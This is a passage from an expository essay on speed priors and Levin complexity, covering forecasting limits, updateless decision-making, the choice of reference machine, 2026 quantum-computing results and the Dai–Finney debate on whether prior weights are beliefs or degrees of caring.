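Predictable sequences take fewer steps to forecast because their weight is higher, so the computer can stop earlier. If a program p prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, S gives them a weight of at least 2^(−2 × length of p)/f(n), up to a constant factor, and the number of steps needed is roughly the inverse of that weight. To make a forecast, the computer also needs the weight of the wrong continuation. For this, the proof uses a program that runs p for n symbols and then prints the other bit. Storing n in this program takes about 2 log2(n) bits, and because the exponent counts each bit twice, they add a factor of n⁴ to the number of steps. The total is polynomial in n, but it includes a factor of 2^(2 × length of p), which is about a million for a 10-bit program and about 10^60 for a 100-bit program.

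### A sequence that defeats every fast approximation

One might hope for a cleverer algorithm that approximates S_Kt in polynomial time for every string. Filan and colleagues prove that there is none by turning any such algorithm against itself. Call the supposed algorithm A, and construct a sequence one symbol at a time:

1. Use A to estimate the probability that the next symbol is 0 and the probability that it is 1.
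2. Write down the symbol with the lower probability, or 1 if they are equal.
3. Repeat with the longer history.

A forecaster that uses A, and announces 0 in case of a tie, is wrong at every step. If A runs in polynomial time, so does the program that writes the sequence, because it only calls A a couple of times per symbol. The sequence would then be deterministic and computable in polynomial time, so S_Kt could make only logarithmically many errors on it. Nearly the same limit would apply to A, since underestimating every weight by 10 per cent, for example, adds only about 0.1 to D. The forecaster would therefore make n errors in n steps but also at most a multiple of log n, which is impossible for large n, so A can't run in polynomial time. A similar argument works for S, which also learns every deterministic sequence that is computable in polynomial time.

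A simple forecaster illustrates the construction. It estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of symbols so far plus two. At first the probabilities are equal, so the sequence starts with 1. The forecaster now gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 0. This makes the probabilities equal again, and the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010…, which a very short program can print, yet the forecaster never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. S_Kt would soon predict the sequence well.

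The argument applies to other priors too. Any prior that learns every sequence in a class such as this one must lie outside the class. M can learn every computable sequence because it isn't computable. S can be computed in exponential time, so the sequence that always contradicts an approximation of S can be too. An agent that chooses any computable prior therefore accepts that its forecasts will be wrong at every step in some computable worlds.

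### What researchers know about Levin complexity

Levin complexity, on which both priors are based, is harder to analyse. Given a string x and a number k, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether Kt(x) is at most k. When Goldberg and colleagues discussed the problem in October 2026, it was still unknown whether polynomial time would be enough, though most researchers believe it would not. Brandt (2024) showed in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* that no deterministic algorithm can solve the problem in linear time. According to the abstract, a proof that polynomial time is not enough would avoid some known barriers to similar proofs elsewhere in complexity theory.

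Researchers have made more progress with variants. In one, a string's complexity depends on the best program that uses random bits to print it with probability at least two thirds. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that no efficient randomized algorithm can estimate this complexity. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, prove lower bounds for variants in which programs may also make guesses.

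The priors have been proved hard to approximate and Kt has not, because the proof for the priors needs a forecast at every step. Each forecast requires a ratio between the total weights of two continuations. For each continuation, Kt gives only the smallest value of program length plus log running time among the programs that produce it. A fast algorithm for Kt would not necessarily provide the forecasts needed to construct the adversarial sequence.

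### From forecasts to actions

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent based on M, as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, though others may do better in particular environments. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, replaces M with S and calls the resulting agent AIS. Its predictions of its observations, given its past observations and actions, converge to the true probabilities if S dominates the true distribution. Schmidhuber's example is a world whose history comes from a process like the one behind S, but run less efficiently or on a different computer.

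Once it has the weights, the agent must still compare policies. Suppose it sees a bit and then chooses between two actions, m times in a row. With m = 1 there are four policies, as in the example of the umbrella and the sky. With m = 3 a policy needs 14 instructions, one for every sequence of observations, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 policies. With m = 10 a policy needs 2,046 instructions, and the number of policies has 616 digits.

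AIXI and AIS can find the best policy without listing every policy. They can start with the last action, pick the better option after each possible history, average over the observation that comes before it, and work backwards to the first action. The work is proportional to the number of histories, which is 4^m, or about a million for m = 10. This method works because their environments receive only the agent's actions as input. Leike points out that such an agent has no reason to depart from its plan later, so AIS could equally well choose its policy once.

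In worlds that contain predictors, working backwards in this way fails, and in general the agent has to compare whole policies.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) studies Self-AIXI, an agent that tries to avoid exhaustive search by learning from experience. It keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and adjusts the weights by how well each policy predicts the agent's own actions. It uses these predictions to improve its estimates of the value of actions, and under suitable assumptions it eventually does as well as AIXI. An agent that must commit before it observes anything has no experience to learn from unless it simulates some.

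### How errors in the prior affect the policy

Since the agent can use only an approximation of its prior, it may choose the wrong policy. The loss is limited if utilities have a limited range. Let V(π) be the expected utility of policy π under the exact prior, and V′(π) its expected utility under the approximation. Suppose that the two never differ by more than δ. Let π* be the best policy under the exact prior and π′ the best under the approximation. Then

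V(π′) ≥ V′(π′) − δ ≥ V′(π*) − δ ≥ V(π*) − 2δ.

Leike proves that when utilities lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values under two probability distributions differ by at most δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to any event. An agent that chooses the best policy under an approximate prior therefore loses at most 2δ compared with the best policy under the exact prior. If the approximation gets every history's weight right to within 1 per cent, δ is at most 0.01 and the agent loses at most 0.02. If utilities are unbounded, small errors in the weights can cause losses of any size.

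A small approximation error can still reverse a decision, but only when the options are close in value. In Nesov's problem, suppose the tails world has weight 0.99 and the heads world 0.01. Paying is then worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1. If the approximation makes the weight of the heads world 2 per cent too low, paying appears to be worth −$1 and the agent refuses. This is the wrong policy, but its expected loss under the exact prior is only $1.

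This also means that an updateless agent may need far less computation than the table of computing times suggests. Those times are for calculating a single string's weight to within a small fraction of that weight. An agent that updates needs this accuracy because it divides by the weight of its observed history. After 20 random bits, S gives the history a weight of around 2^(−40), so an absolute error of one thousandth would make the result meaningless. An updateless agent doesn't divide by this weight, so it needs each policy's total value only to within a small fraction of the full range of utilities.

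With S, such an agent can stop after ten phases. The later phases have a combined weight of at most 2^(−10) across all histories of a given length, so if utilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses less than one thousandth by ignoring them. Filan and colleagues count 18,434 steps for the first ten phases, though in worlds that respond to the agent's policy, the agent may have to run these phases again for each policy it considers. With S_Kt, the same method needs about 2,000 phases and more than 2^2000 steps, unless the agent samples programs at random.

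The ten-phase calculation saves computation, but it gives no useful instruction for what to do after 20 random bits, because all the worlds that begin with those bits have a combined weight far below the permitted error. A policy can therefore be within one thousandth of the best under the prior and still contain an arbitrary instruction for the situation the agent actually faces. An agent that updates would work out what to do when that situation arose.

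### What few errors do not guarantee

If a world contains no predictors, a policy chosen in advance makes the same choices as an agent that updates, so the loss bounds apply to it too. But the constants in these bounds depend on the world. If a world's shortest program has 10,000 bits, there can be about 10,000 errors before the forecasts become reliable, and no single number limits the errors in all worlds. The bounds describe the long run, but a policy must also specify what to do before the forecasts become reliable.

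The bounds also use the same maximum loss for every step. In the deterministic example, S_Kt made at most 29 errors in a million steps. That is a very good record if each error costs $1, but the bound does not rule out an error at a step that decides whether the agent loses everything it has.

There is a further gap for agents, because they see only the results of their own actions. Leike proves that an agent using a version of S_Kt for environments learns the value of its own policy, on average over time, if the environment is estimable in polynomial time and the agent cares mainly about a limited stretch of the future. It need not learn the value of other policies. If the prior makes it expect something terrible behind a door, it may never open the door, and it may miss a fortune there even though all its forecasts are correct. AIXI has the same problem. According to *Embedded Universal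 Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this is false for some choices of the universal prior.

In worlds with predictors, an updateless agent's policy depends on the prior's original weights, so even a perfect forecasting record would not determine what the agent does. The loss bounds are not sensitive to those weights. Adding seven bits to a world's program divides its weight under S_Kt by 128. In a deterministic world, this allows at most seven more errors, after which an agent that updates has made up for the difference. In Nesov's problem, if the two worlds would otherwise have equal weights, seven extra bits in the heads world's program are enough to make the updateless agent refuse to pay, however much evidence it later sees.

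## Choosing the reference machine, and what the prior then says about the world

Program length and running time both depend on the machine that runs the program. Replacing one reference machine with another changes M's weights by at most a fixed factor. Speed priors have no such limit, because a history that one machine prints quickly may take another machine exponentially longer to print. This connects the choice of prior to the physical question of whether large quantum computers can work.

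### Imitating one machine on another

Suppose machine B can run any program written for machine A once it has read a 20-bit interpreter. Each program for A then has a counterpart on B that is 20 bits longer, so M on B gives every history at least 2^(−20), about one millionth, of its weight on A. An interpreter for B that runs on A gives a similar limit in the other direction. These limits are wide enough to matter to an updateless agent, since seven extra bits can reverse its decision in Nesov's problem.

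Interpreting a program also takes time. Under S_Kt, a program that runs for t steps on A contributes 2^(−length) / t. If B needs t² steps to imitate t steps of A, the program contributes 2^(−length − 20) / t² on B. The slowdown therefore divides the contribution by a further factor of t, which is a million for a run of a million steps.

Slowdowns of this size occur between ordinary computers. To check whether the two halves of a 1,000-symbol string match, a machine with one tape has to carry symbols across one at a time, which takes about half a million steps. A machine with two tapes can copy one half and read both side by side in about two thousand steps. For this reason, Schmidhuber recommends a reference machine with several tapes.

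An agent that updates can tolerate a polynomial slowdown from a change of reference machine. In worlds that are estimable in polynomial time, the slowdown adds only a multiple of log n to D, the quantity that limits S_Kt's extra errors. An exponential slowdown could add a multiple of n, and the limit would then guarantee nothing. An updateless agent is more sensitive to the choice of machine because its policy depends on the original weights. Suppose the programs for the two worlds in Nesov's problem have equal length and each take a million steps on a two-tape machine. On a one-tape machine, the tails program still takes a million steps, but the heads program takes a trillion. Under S_Kt, the agent pays if its reference machine has two tapes and refuses if it has one.

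In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber remarks that the speed prior S would not be essentially different if it were defined on another machine. That holds if the machines can simulate each other with only a constant slowdown. The extended Church–Turing thesis is a weaker assumption. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) state it as the claim that a probabilistic Turing machine can efficiently simulate any realistic model of computation. They note that working quantum computers might make it false.

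### Dai's two machines

Describing the state of a quantum computer with n qubits can take 2^n complex numbers, called amplitudes. Measuring the qubits yields each n-bit string with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel, and quantum algorithms use this to suppress wrong answers. An ordinary, or classical, computer can track all the amplitudes, so a quantum computer cannot solve any problem that is classically uncomputable. But for 100 qubits, this takes about 10^30 numbers.

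On 19 December 2000, Dai pointed out that some strings would be much faster to compute on a quantum machine than on a classical one, so S seemed to depend heavily on the model of computation. Schmidhuber replied the next day that the theory did not assume, and quantum physics did not require, any machine more powerful than a general Turing machine. This is correct about what machines can compute, but Dai's point was about speed.

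Dai's other example was the self-copying computer, which could also join the outputs of its copies. Dai called the resulting method FASTER. Its fifth phase runs every program of up to 32 bits for 32 steps. There can be about four billion such programs, so an ordinary computer running them one after another might need 137 billion steps, while the self-copying machine needs 32 units of time.

On this machine, all n-bit strings, including random ones, appear in time roughly proportional to n, so Schmidhuber's postulate gives no reason to penalize random strings heavily. Dai concluded that a speed prior based on FASTER would satisfy the postulate without implying that apparent randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator. Whether a speed prior has that implication therefore depends on the machine as well as the postulate.

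Schmidhuber objects that a machine that copies itself endlessly leads to uncountable sets, but this applies only if the machine runs forever. After any finite time there are finitely many copies, and an ordinary computer could eventually print everything they have printed. The remaining objection is that such machines needlessly complicate the explanation of the world. They could not keep doubling in ordinary space, because copies spreading from one place at limited speed fill a volume that grows only as the cube of time. This limit doesn't exclude them as reference machines, which are mathematical devices and need not fit into our space. To exclude them, one has to appeal to simplicity or to what we have observed.

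### The Great Programmer

Schmidhuber argues for S by imagining a Great Programmer who computes all possible worlds. Drawing a single world at random would require a source of true randomness, which has no short explanation. Running every program requires no such source, but it takes time. A Great Programmer with large but limited resources would therefore choose the fastest way to run them all, which Schmidhuber takes to be FAST. The worlds could also be by-products of a Levin search for something else.

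An observer in one of these worlds can infer that the Great Programmer had enough resources to compute at least one copy of it, but can't tell which phase FAST has reached. Schmidhuber thinks it natural for the observer to assume that anything requiring n units of resources has a prior probability inversely proportional to n, which leads to S.

In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber compares worlds to the files on a personal computer. Most files took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours, and very few took days. The comparison makes it plausible that slower worlds should get less prior probability, but it doesn't show that the probability should be exactly inversely proportional to running time. Also, most files are quick to compute partly because the people who make them dislike waiting.

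The argument also depends on what computer the Great Programmer has. Dai introduced the self-copying machine by supposing that the Great Programmer had one, which would make FASTER the fastest method. If the Great Programmer had a quantum computer, worlds with large quantum computers could be simulated quickly. An agent that uses this argument to choose a reference machine must therefore guess what machine runs its world. An agent that wants a speed prior only because it can compute one doesn't need the argument, but it needs some other reason to prefer one machine.

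### Predictions about physics

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber assumes that our universe's history comes from S, or from a less efficient process that S dominates. From this he predicts, among other things, that the universe will not get many times older than it is now and that all apparent randomness comes from a fast pseudorandom generator. The timing of neutron decay would then follow a hidden pattern, and so would the measured spins of entangled particles, which quantum theory treats as random but correlated even over long distances.

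This prediction depends on S's double penalty for length, as Dai pointed out, so an agent using S_Kt has no reason to expect it. Finding the generator would confirm the prediction, but a failed search would not refute it, because simple rules can be hard to detect. The second billion binary digits of π look random although a very short program prints them. Missing data can also hide a simple rule. Someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 from the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 will probably not recognize it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that there is no known limit on how long the search might take.

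Schmidhuber also predicts that algorithms depending on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well. Their success would be weak evidence against S, because many such algorithms work well with pseudorandom numbers. Failure would be more informative, because if an algorithm that should work with random inputs kept failing when they came from radioactive decay, physicists would have reason to look for a pattern in the decays.

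The most testable prediction is that large-scale quantum computing will not work well, because it would require exponentially growing resources. In the lecture, Schmidhuber allows that quantum computers may succeed in simulating quantum systems, but does not expect a universal one that can break cryptographic codes. A working code-breaking quantum computer would contradict this. Schmidhuber did not say how many qubits count as large-scale, or how poorly such a machine must perform to fit the prediction.

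### How large a quantum computer would matter

We can get a rough idea by comparing two programs for our world. Program Q follows quantum theory wherever an experiment could reveal a departure from it, and uses faster approximations elsewhere. Program C is 50 bits longer because it adds a rule that makes large quantum computers fail. Suppose computing everything else in either world takes 2^200 steps. For comparison, Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter, or about 2^181 operations per kilogram in an hour.

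If Q has to track every amplitude, a quantum computer with n qubits adds about 2^n steps. The total depends almost entirely on the larger of 2^200 and 2^n:

| Largest quantum computer | Comparison under S_Kt | Comparison under S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 qubits | Q ahead, 2^50 to 1 | Q ahead, 2^100 to 1 |
| 300 qubits | C ahead, 2^50 to 1 | Equal |
| 1,000 qubits | C ahead, 2^750 to 1 | C ahead, 2^700 to 1 |

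Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, but the pattern does not depend on them. A small quantum computer adds almost nothing to the time needed to compute a universe, even if no supercomputer could simulate it. A speed prior on a classical machine therefore does not rule out small quantum computers. It favours worlds where quantum computers stop working at some size beyond the point where simulating them would take longer than computing the rest of the universe. They stop working at a smaller size under S_Kt than under S, because S_Kt penalises the extra rule less.

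### Error correction in 2026

Whether quantum computers can grow depends mainly on errors. Physical qubits are too unreliable for long calculations, so engineers spread one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly check for faults. The code distance measures this redundancy. Increasing it makes logical errors rarer if the physical error rate is below a threshold, but above that threshold the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code can remove.

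Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored logical qubits on Helios-1, a trapped-ion machine built by the company Quantinuum. According to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), it has 98 physical qubits. Each run included 20 rounds of checks:

| Code distance | Physical qubits used | Runs | Failed runs | Logical errors per round |
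|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 in a million |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 in a million |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

Each increase in distance reduced the error rate about twelvefold. The last rate is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 in a million. If the trend continued, a code of distance 11 would use 181 physical qubits and fail about once in 29 million rounds. The fault signals were significantly correlated only within a round and between neighbouring rounds. This matters because faults that persisted or spread would be much harder to correct.

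These results count against a world in which some new source of error stops quantum computers at a very small size. They do not yet test the exponential growth in computing time that Schmidhuber had in mind. Lavasani and colleagues also ran calculations on pairs of logical qubits, and the error per operation fell from about 700 to 70 in a million when the distance increased from 3 to 5. But they used only Clifford gates, a limited set of operations that a classical computer can simulate efficiently for any number of qubits. Program Q could therefore include an enormous machine of this kind with little extra computation.

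*Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (July 2026) reports a set of logical gates that generates all the Clifford gates, with repeated error checks and without discarding faulty runs. Universal quantum computing also needs something beyond Clifford gates, such as specially prepared magic states. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) describes neutral-atom experiments with up to 48 logical qubits, including circuits with 48 non-Clifford gates. Storing the amplitudes of 48 qubits would take about two petabytes, which fits in the memory of the largest supercomputers.

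### Classical computers catch up

Other experiments use physical qubits without full error correction and aim to produce output that classical computers cannot reproduce in a reasonable time. The task is usually sampling, in which the device prints random strings with the probabilities that a particular circuit determines. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) points out that such an experiment supports a finite claim about one device, one task, and existing or foreseeable classical computers.

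In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor produced its samples in 200 seconds. The best available estimate for a classical computer was 10,000 years, but it assumed a particular algorithm. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how better algorithms reduced the classical time to days, hours and then minutes, and eventually produced better samples faster than the quantum processor had.

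A similar exchange took place in 2026. On 30 July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit experiment that they considered beyond leading classical methods. It used the approach of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), which starts with Clifford gates so that the experimenters can measure the quality of the output, and adds T gates to make the circuit harder to simulate. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) simulated the circuit the following month. The experimenters then posted a revised 64-qubit circuit that this method seemed unable to simulate.

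In November, Qiu and colleagues sampled from the revised circuit, and from an earlier 70-qubit one without T gates, on eight graphics processors. Fidelity here measures how close the output is to that of a perfect device, which scores 1:

| Circuit | Quantum computer | Classical computer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | 1,950 seconds, fidelity about 0.37 | 1,265 seconds, exact apart from rounding |
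| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | 870 seconds, fidelity at least 0.349 | 864 seconds, fidelity at least 0.908 |

They found that the method of checking the output had made the circuit with T gates easier to simulate. The experimenters could place T gates only where they would not disturb the error checks, and most such places were late in the circuit, where the gates add little to the work of simulating it classically. This weakness is specific to one design, so it does not suggest that all quantum computations are easy to simulate classically. The simulation method for the other circuit still needs memory that grows exponentially, from 256 gibibytes at 70 qubits to a thousand times as much at 90.

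At least one recent experiment had no classical match when it appeared. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 61 qubits to collect a million samples in 19 seconds. They estimate that Frontier, one of the largest supercomputers, would need more than a century. The samples were very noisy, scoring 0.0023 where a perfect device would score about 1, and the estimate again assumes a particular method of simulation. Even if the estimate is right, the simulation would take about 10^27 operations, or roughly 2^90, far fewer than the 2^200 steps that the rest of the world takes in the example.

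The prediction about quantum computers has so far neither failed nor passed a serious test. Error correction is improving as quantum theory predicts, which makes a failure at larger sizes less plausible. But Qiu and colleagues state that the fault-tolerant devices needed for applications such as factoring large numbers do not yet exist.

### What a large machine would refute

Suppose engineers built a quantum computer with thousands of reliable logical qubits, it performed long calculations correctly, and no fast classical method could reproduce its results. A speed prior on a classical machine would then give our world extremely little weight. That would be strong evidence against Schmidhuber's hypothesis that our history comes from S on a classical machine.

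Factoring would be a convenient test because anyone can check the answer by multiplication, but it would be less conclusive than it looks, since program C could use a classical factoring method to get the right answers. For numbers of the size now used in cryptography, the fastest known classical methods take far fewer steps than 2^200. C would have to be longer to contain the method and a way to recognize when to use it. A machine that succeeded at many unrelated tasks would be harder to explain in this way.

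The result would not refute speed priors in general. The theorems about S and S_Kt would remain true, though their guarantees for worlds that a classical computer can handle in polynomial time might no longer cover ours. An agent that updates could still recover. In the example with a 1,000-qubit computer, S_Kt initially gives C 2^750 times the weight of Q, so the agent could make up to about 750 wrong predictions before Q's weight matched C's. An updateless agent would keep the original ratio and continue to choose its policy mainly for worlds in which such computers fail.

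### Counting time on a quantum machine

An obvious repair keeps the speed prior's formula but counts running time on a quantum reference machine. A calculation that takes a quantum computer a million steps then counts as about a million steps, however many amplitudes a classical simulation would have to track. In the comparison between Q and C, the exponential time penalty disappears, and Q gets a higher prior probability because it is shorter.

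The repair can also remove the prediction about randomness. A quantum program may print different strings on different runs, so it is natural to multiply its contribution to a string's weight by the probability that it prints that string. One short program can prepare n qubits, measure them, and print the results in about n steps. It prints each n-bit string with probability 2^(−n), so even with S's double penalty for program length, every random string gets a weight of around 2^(−n) / n. Classical S gives most of them about 2^(−2n). Adding a coin-tossing instruction to a classical machine would have the same effect. Schmidhuber would object to such an instruction, as he would to any source of true randomness, because it leaves part of the world unexplained.

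Catt and Hutter propose a different use of quantum computers: calculating the ordinary speed prior S faster, without changing its weights. Their main algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up, which reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. If this applied to the whole calculation of S for a 40-bit string, the time would fall from 38 million years to about 18 minutes. They also describe an exponential speed-up for a cruder approximation, but consider one unlikely for S itself. One obstacle is that the weights are often so small that the error exceeds the result unless the computer runs a great many trials. This matters less to an updateless agent, which can ignore differences that are small compared with the full range of utilities.

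A speed prior on a quantum machine remains computable, since a classical computer can simulate each program for as long as necessary. But a program can run for up to 512 steps in the first ten phases of FAST, and the known classical methods may take exponentially longer to simulate that many quantum steps. An agent without a quantum computer might therefore find that the repaired prior takes too much computation to use.

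Someone who knew only the mathematics of computation would have little reason to single out quantum machines. We consider them because a century of experiments supports quantum theory. An agent that chooses a quantum reference machine for this reason has fitted its prior to evidence before committing to it. Schmidhuber's case against the self-copying machine also rests partly on a lack of evidence that the world needs one. This is ordinary learning for an agent that updates, but an updateless agent would be revising its weights in response to evidence before committing never to revise them again.

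The agent could try to avoid this by mixing priors. If it gives half its weight to a speed prior on a classical machine and half to one on a quantum machine, every world keeps at least half the weight it has under either prior, a loss of at most one bit. But the agent must still decide which machines to include. The self-copying machine would be a candidate, and so would a classical machine with a special instruction that prints the history of one slow world at one symbol per step. If the agent included every machine of this kind, with a weight that halves for each bit of the machine's description, every slow world would be fast on some machine in the mixture. The discount for slow worlds would largely disappear, and the agent would be back to a prior close to M, which it cannot compute.

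## Deciding before and after the evidence: the quantum computer example

An agent with a speed prior on a classical machine expects large quantum computers to fail. On a mailing list in December 2001 and January 2002, Wei Dai and Hal Finney, a software developer who worked on encryption, discussed what such an agent would do if it saw one succeed. Dai thought the agent would go on acting as if quantum computers were impossible. Judging by the weights that speed priors assign, a modest number of successes would usually be enough to change what the agent does, but it would not pay for the tests itself.

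### The bank key

In January 2002, Dai imagined someone who wants to crack a bank's encryption key, which is worth $4 million to them. They can build a quantum computer for $2 million or a classical one for $3 million. Someone who accepts the universal prior M thinks both would work and builds the quantum computer because it is cheaper. Someone who accepts the speed prior thinks the quantum computer will very likely fail and builds the classical one.

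Let q be the probability that the quantum computer works, and suppose that the classical one is certain to work:

| Choice | Profit if quantum computers work | Profit if they fail | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the quantum computer | +$2 million | −$2 million | (4q − 2) × $1 million |
| Build the classical computer | +$1 million | +$1 million | $1 million |

The quantum computer is the better choice when 4q − 2 is greater than 1, which means q is greater than 3/4. When q is between 1/2 and 3/4, the quantum computer would make money on average, but less than the classical one. The threshold is lower if there is time for a second attempt. Someone whose quantum computer fails can then build the classical one and lose only $1 million overall, so the expected profit from trying the quantum computer first is (3q − 1) million dollars. This exceeds $1 million when q is greater than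 2/3.

Dai then described the same choice without probabilities. Suppose fast-to-compute and slow-to-compute worlds both exist, and quantum computers work only in the slow ones. Someone who adopts the speed prior knows that their actions affect the slow worlds but doesn't care much what happens there. q is then the share of the person's concern that goes to worlds where quantum computers work, and the threshold is still 3/4.

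### Belief or degree of caring

Dai was already moving towards this view in February 2001, when Dai (2001) wrote in *no need for anthropic reasoning* that one can care about any property of the entire structure of computation, and that beyond this no goals are reasonable or unreasonable. The exchange with Finney began that December, when Dai (2001) proposed a bet in *relevance of the real measure*. Worlds A and B have weights 0.9 and 0.1 and are identical until an experiment, which gives result "a" in A and "b" in B. By the usual calculation, a $10 bet on "a" at even odds is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. But someone who cares only about world B would refuse it, and Dai thought this could be rational even if A were the only real world.

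Finney objected that a world's weight measures how likely people are to experience it. He compared Dai's refuser to someone in a single world who bets on an outcome with a 10 per cent chance because they care only about what happens if it occurs. Such a bet may be rational in a sense, but it will usually turn out badly. Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such people if there were only one world. If all worlds exist, they survive and do well in the worlds they care about, while people who bet the usual way do badly there. Finney thought the two groups were not in symmetrical positions, because we are much less likely to encounter the low-weight worlds. Dai replied that people can care about things they will never observe, as they do when they write wills or set up foundations.

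Finney also imagined simulating two worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one 0.9 and the other 0.1 wouldn't affect their lives, so a weight must be more than a label. But running the first simulation nine times as often could plausibly make its inhabitants' experiences more likely. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the repetitions either, and saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much about the first world.

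A person's bets can't settle the matter, because expected utility multiplies each world's weight by the value of what happens there. Someone who thinks A nine times as likely as B, and cares about them equally, bets in the same way as someone who thinks them equally likely but cares nine times as much about A. Dai agreed that people with the same prior would act alike however they interpreted it. Their interpretations matter when they ask what could justify the prior:

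| | What a world's weight means | What could justify a speed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Dai | How much the agent cares about that world | Only the agent's own preferences |
| Finney | How likely one is to experience that world | Experiments |
| Schmidhuber, according to Dai | How likely one is to be in that world | Logical necessity |

Dai asked Schmidhuber to correct any misinterpretation, and "logical necessity" does seem too strong. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* treats each prior as a theory about where our universe's history comes from. Among the worlds that contain a particular observer, the observer's probability of being in each one is proportional to its prior weight. Schmidhuber argues for S on the grounds that it "seems to make sense" for the observer to assume that the Great Programmer has limited resources. In his Serious Science lecture, he assumes that a program generates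 everything we observe, in the absence of physical evidence to the contrary. These are plausible assumptions about a matter of fact, so his position is closer to Finney's than Dai's summary suggests.

Dai later gave more reasons to doubt that any prior is objectively correct. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai pointed out that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own version of M, and that we don't know what could justify choosing one. Dai's December 2009 post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compared four interpretations of the weights: beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, degrees of reality, and degrees of caring. The choice of weights seems arbitrary under all four, but Dai leaned towards degrees of caring because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

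In the discussion under that post, one reader asked why they shouldn't then choose a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything turns out as they want. The reply was that people don't have such preferences. Someone convinced that all possible worlds were real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets, so they must already care more about simple worlds. This reasonably describes most people, but it doesn't show that the lottery player is making a mistake, and it gives little guidance to anyone still deciding between M and a speed prior.

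### What an experiment changes

On 11 January 2002, Finney asked why anyone should care more or less about slow worlds. He argued that one could build a small quantum computer and see whether it worked. Failure would support the speed prior, and success would support M. He added that if the prior expressed only what someone cared about, it was unclear why an experimental result should change it.

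Dai replied that the result changes which worlds a person can affect, not what they care about. Someone who sees the quantum computer fail can no longer affect the slow worlds, where it worked, at least if there are no predictors, and so can ignore them. Other versions of that person see it work and can ignore the fast worlds, where it failed. The purpose of the experiment is to let people act differently in the two kinds of world. Dai cared about slow worlds as much as fast ones, but regarded this as a preference that needs no justification, like a taste for abstract art.

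Finney's experiment would need a large quantum computer. Speed priors allow for small ones, including those that can already perform some tasks beyond the most powerful conventional supercomputers, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025).

Dai thought that someone with the speed prior wouldn't bother with the experiment. If they saw another person's quantum computer working, they would still act as if quantum computing were impossible, because they would care more about worlds in which they had hallucinated it. Dai suggested that on Schmidhuber's interpretation, they would instead believe that they had hallucinated it.

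### How many successes it takes

We can test Dai's claim by comparing the weights of the two explanations, using invented numbers. In this example, large quantum computers work only in the slow world, which takes 2^100 times as long to compute as the fast world. Every apparent success in the fast world is a fake, such as a hallucination or a planted answer, and each fake adds 10 bits to that world's program. The programs are otherwise equally long.

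The successes should be easy to check, as in Scott Aaronson's example in *More “tweets”* of a box that factors large numbers efficiently.

Each fake divides the fast world's weight by 2^10 under M and S_Kt, and by 2^20 under S, which counts length twice:

| Successes seen | M | S_Kt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | Fast world ahead, 2^100 to 1 | Fast world ahead, 2^100 to 1 |
| 5 | Slow world ahead, 2^50 to 1 | Fast world ahead, 2^50 to 1 | Equal |
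| 6 | Slow world ahead, 2^60 to 1 | Fast world ahead, 2^40 to 1 | Slow world ahead, 2^20 to 1 |
| 10 | Slow world ahead, 2^100 to 1 | Equal | Slow world ahead, 2^100 to 1 |
| 11 | Slow world ahead, 2^110 to 1 | Slow world ahead, 2^10 to 1 | Slow world ahead, 2^120 to 1 |

After ten successes, an agent using S_Kt considers the two worlds equally likely, but it needs a probability above 3/4 to justify building the quantum computer for the bank key. The eleventh success raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. An agent using S considers the worlds equally likely after five successes and builds the quantum computer after the sixth. Dai criticised the second penalty for length in S for making random histories too improbable, but that penalty also makes this agent harder to fool.

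In this illustration, Dai's claim is right about the first few successes but wrong about the later ones. The number of successes needed is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the slowdown, divided by the number of bits needed to fake one success. Under S, the divisor is twice as large. If the slow world took 2^1000 times as long to compute, an agent using S_Kt would need about a hundred successes, and an agent using S about fifty.

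### The same choice without updating

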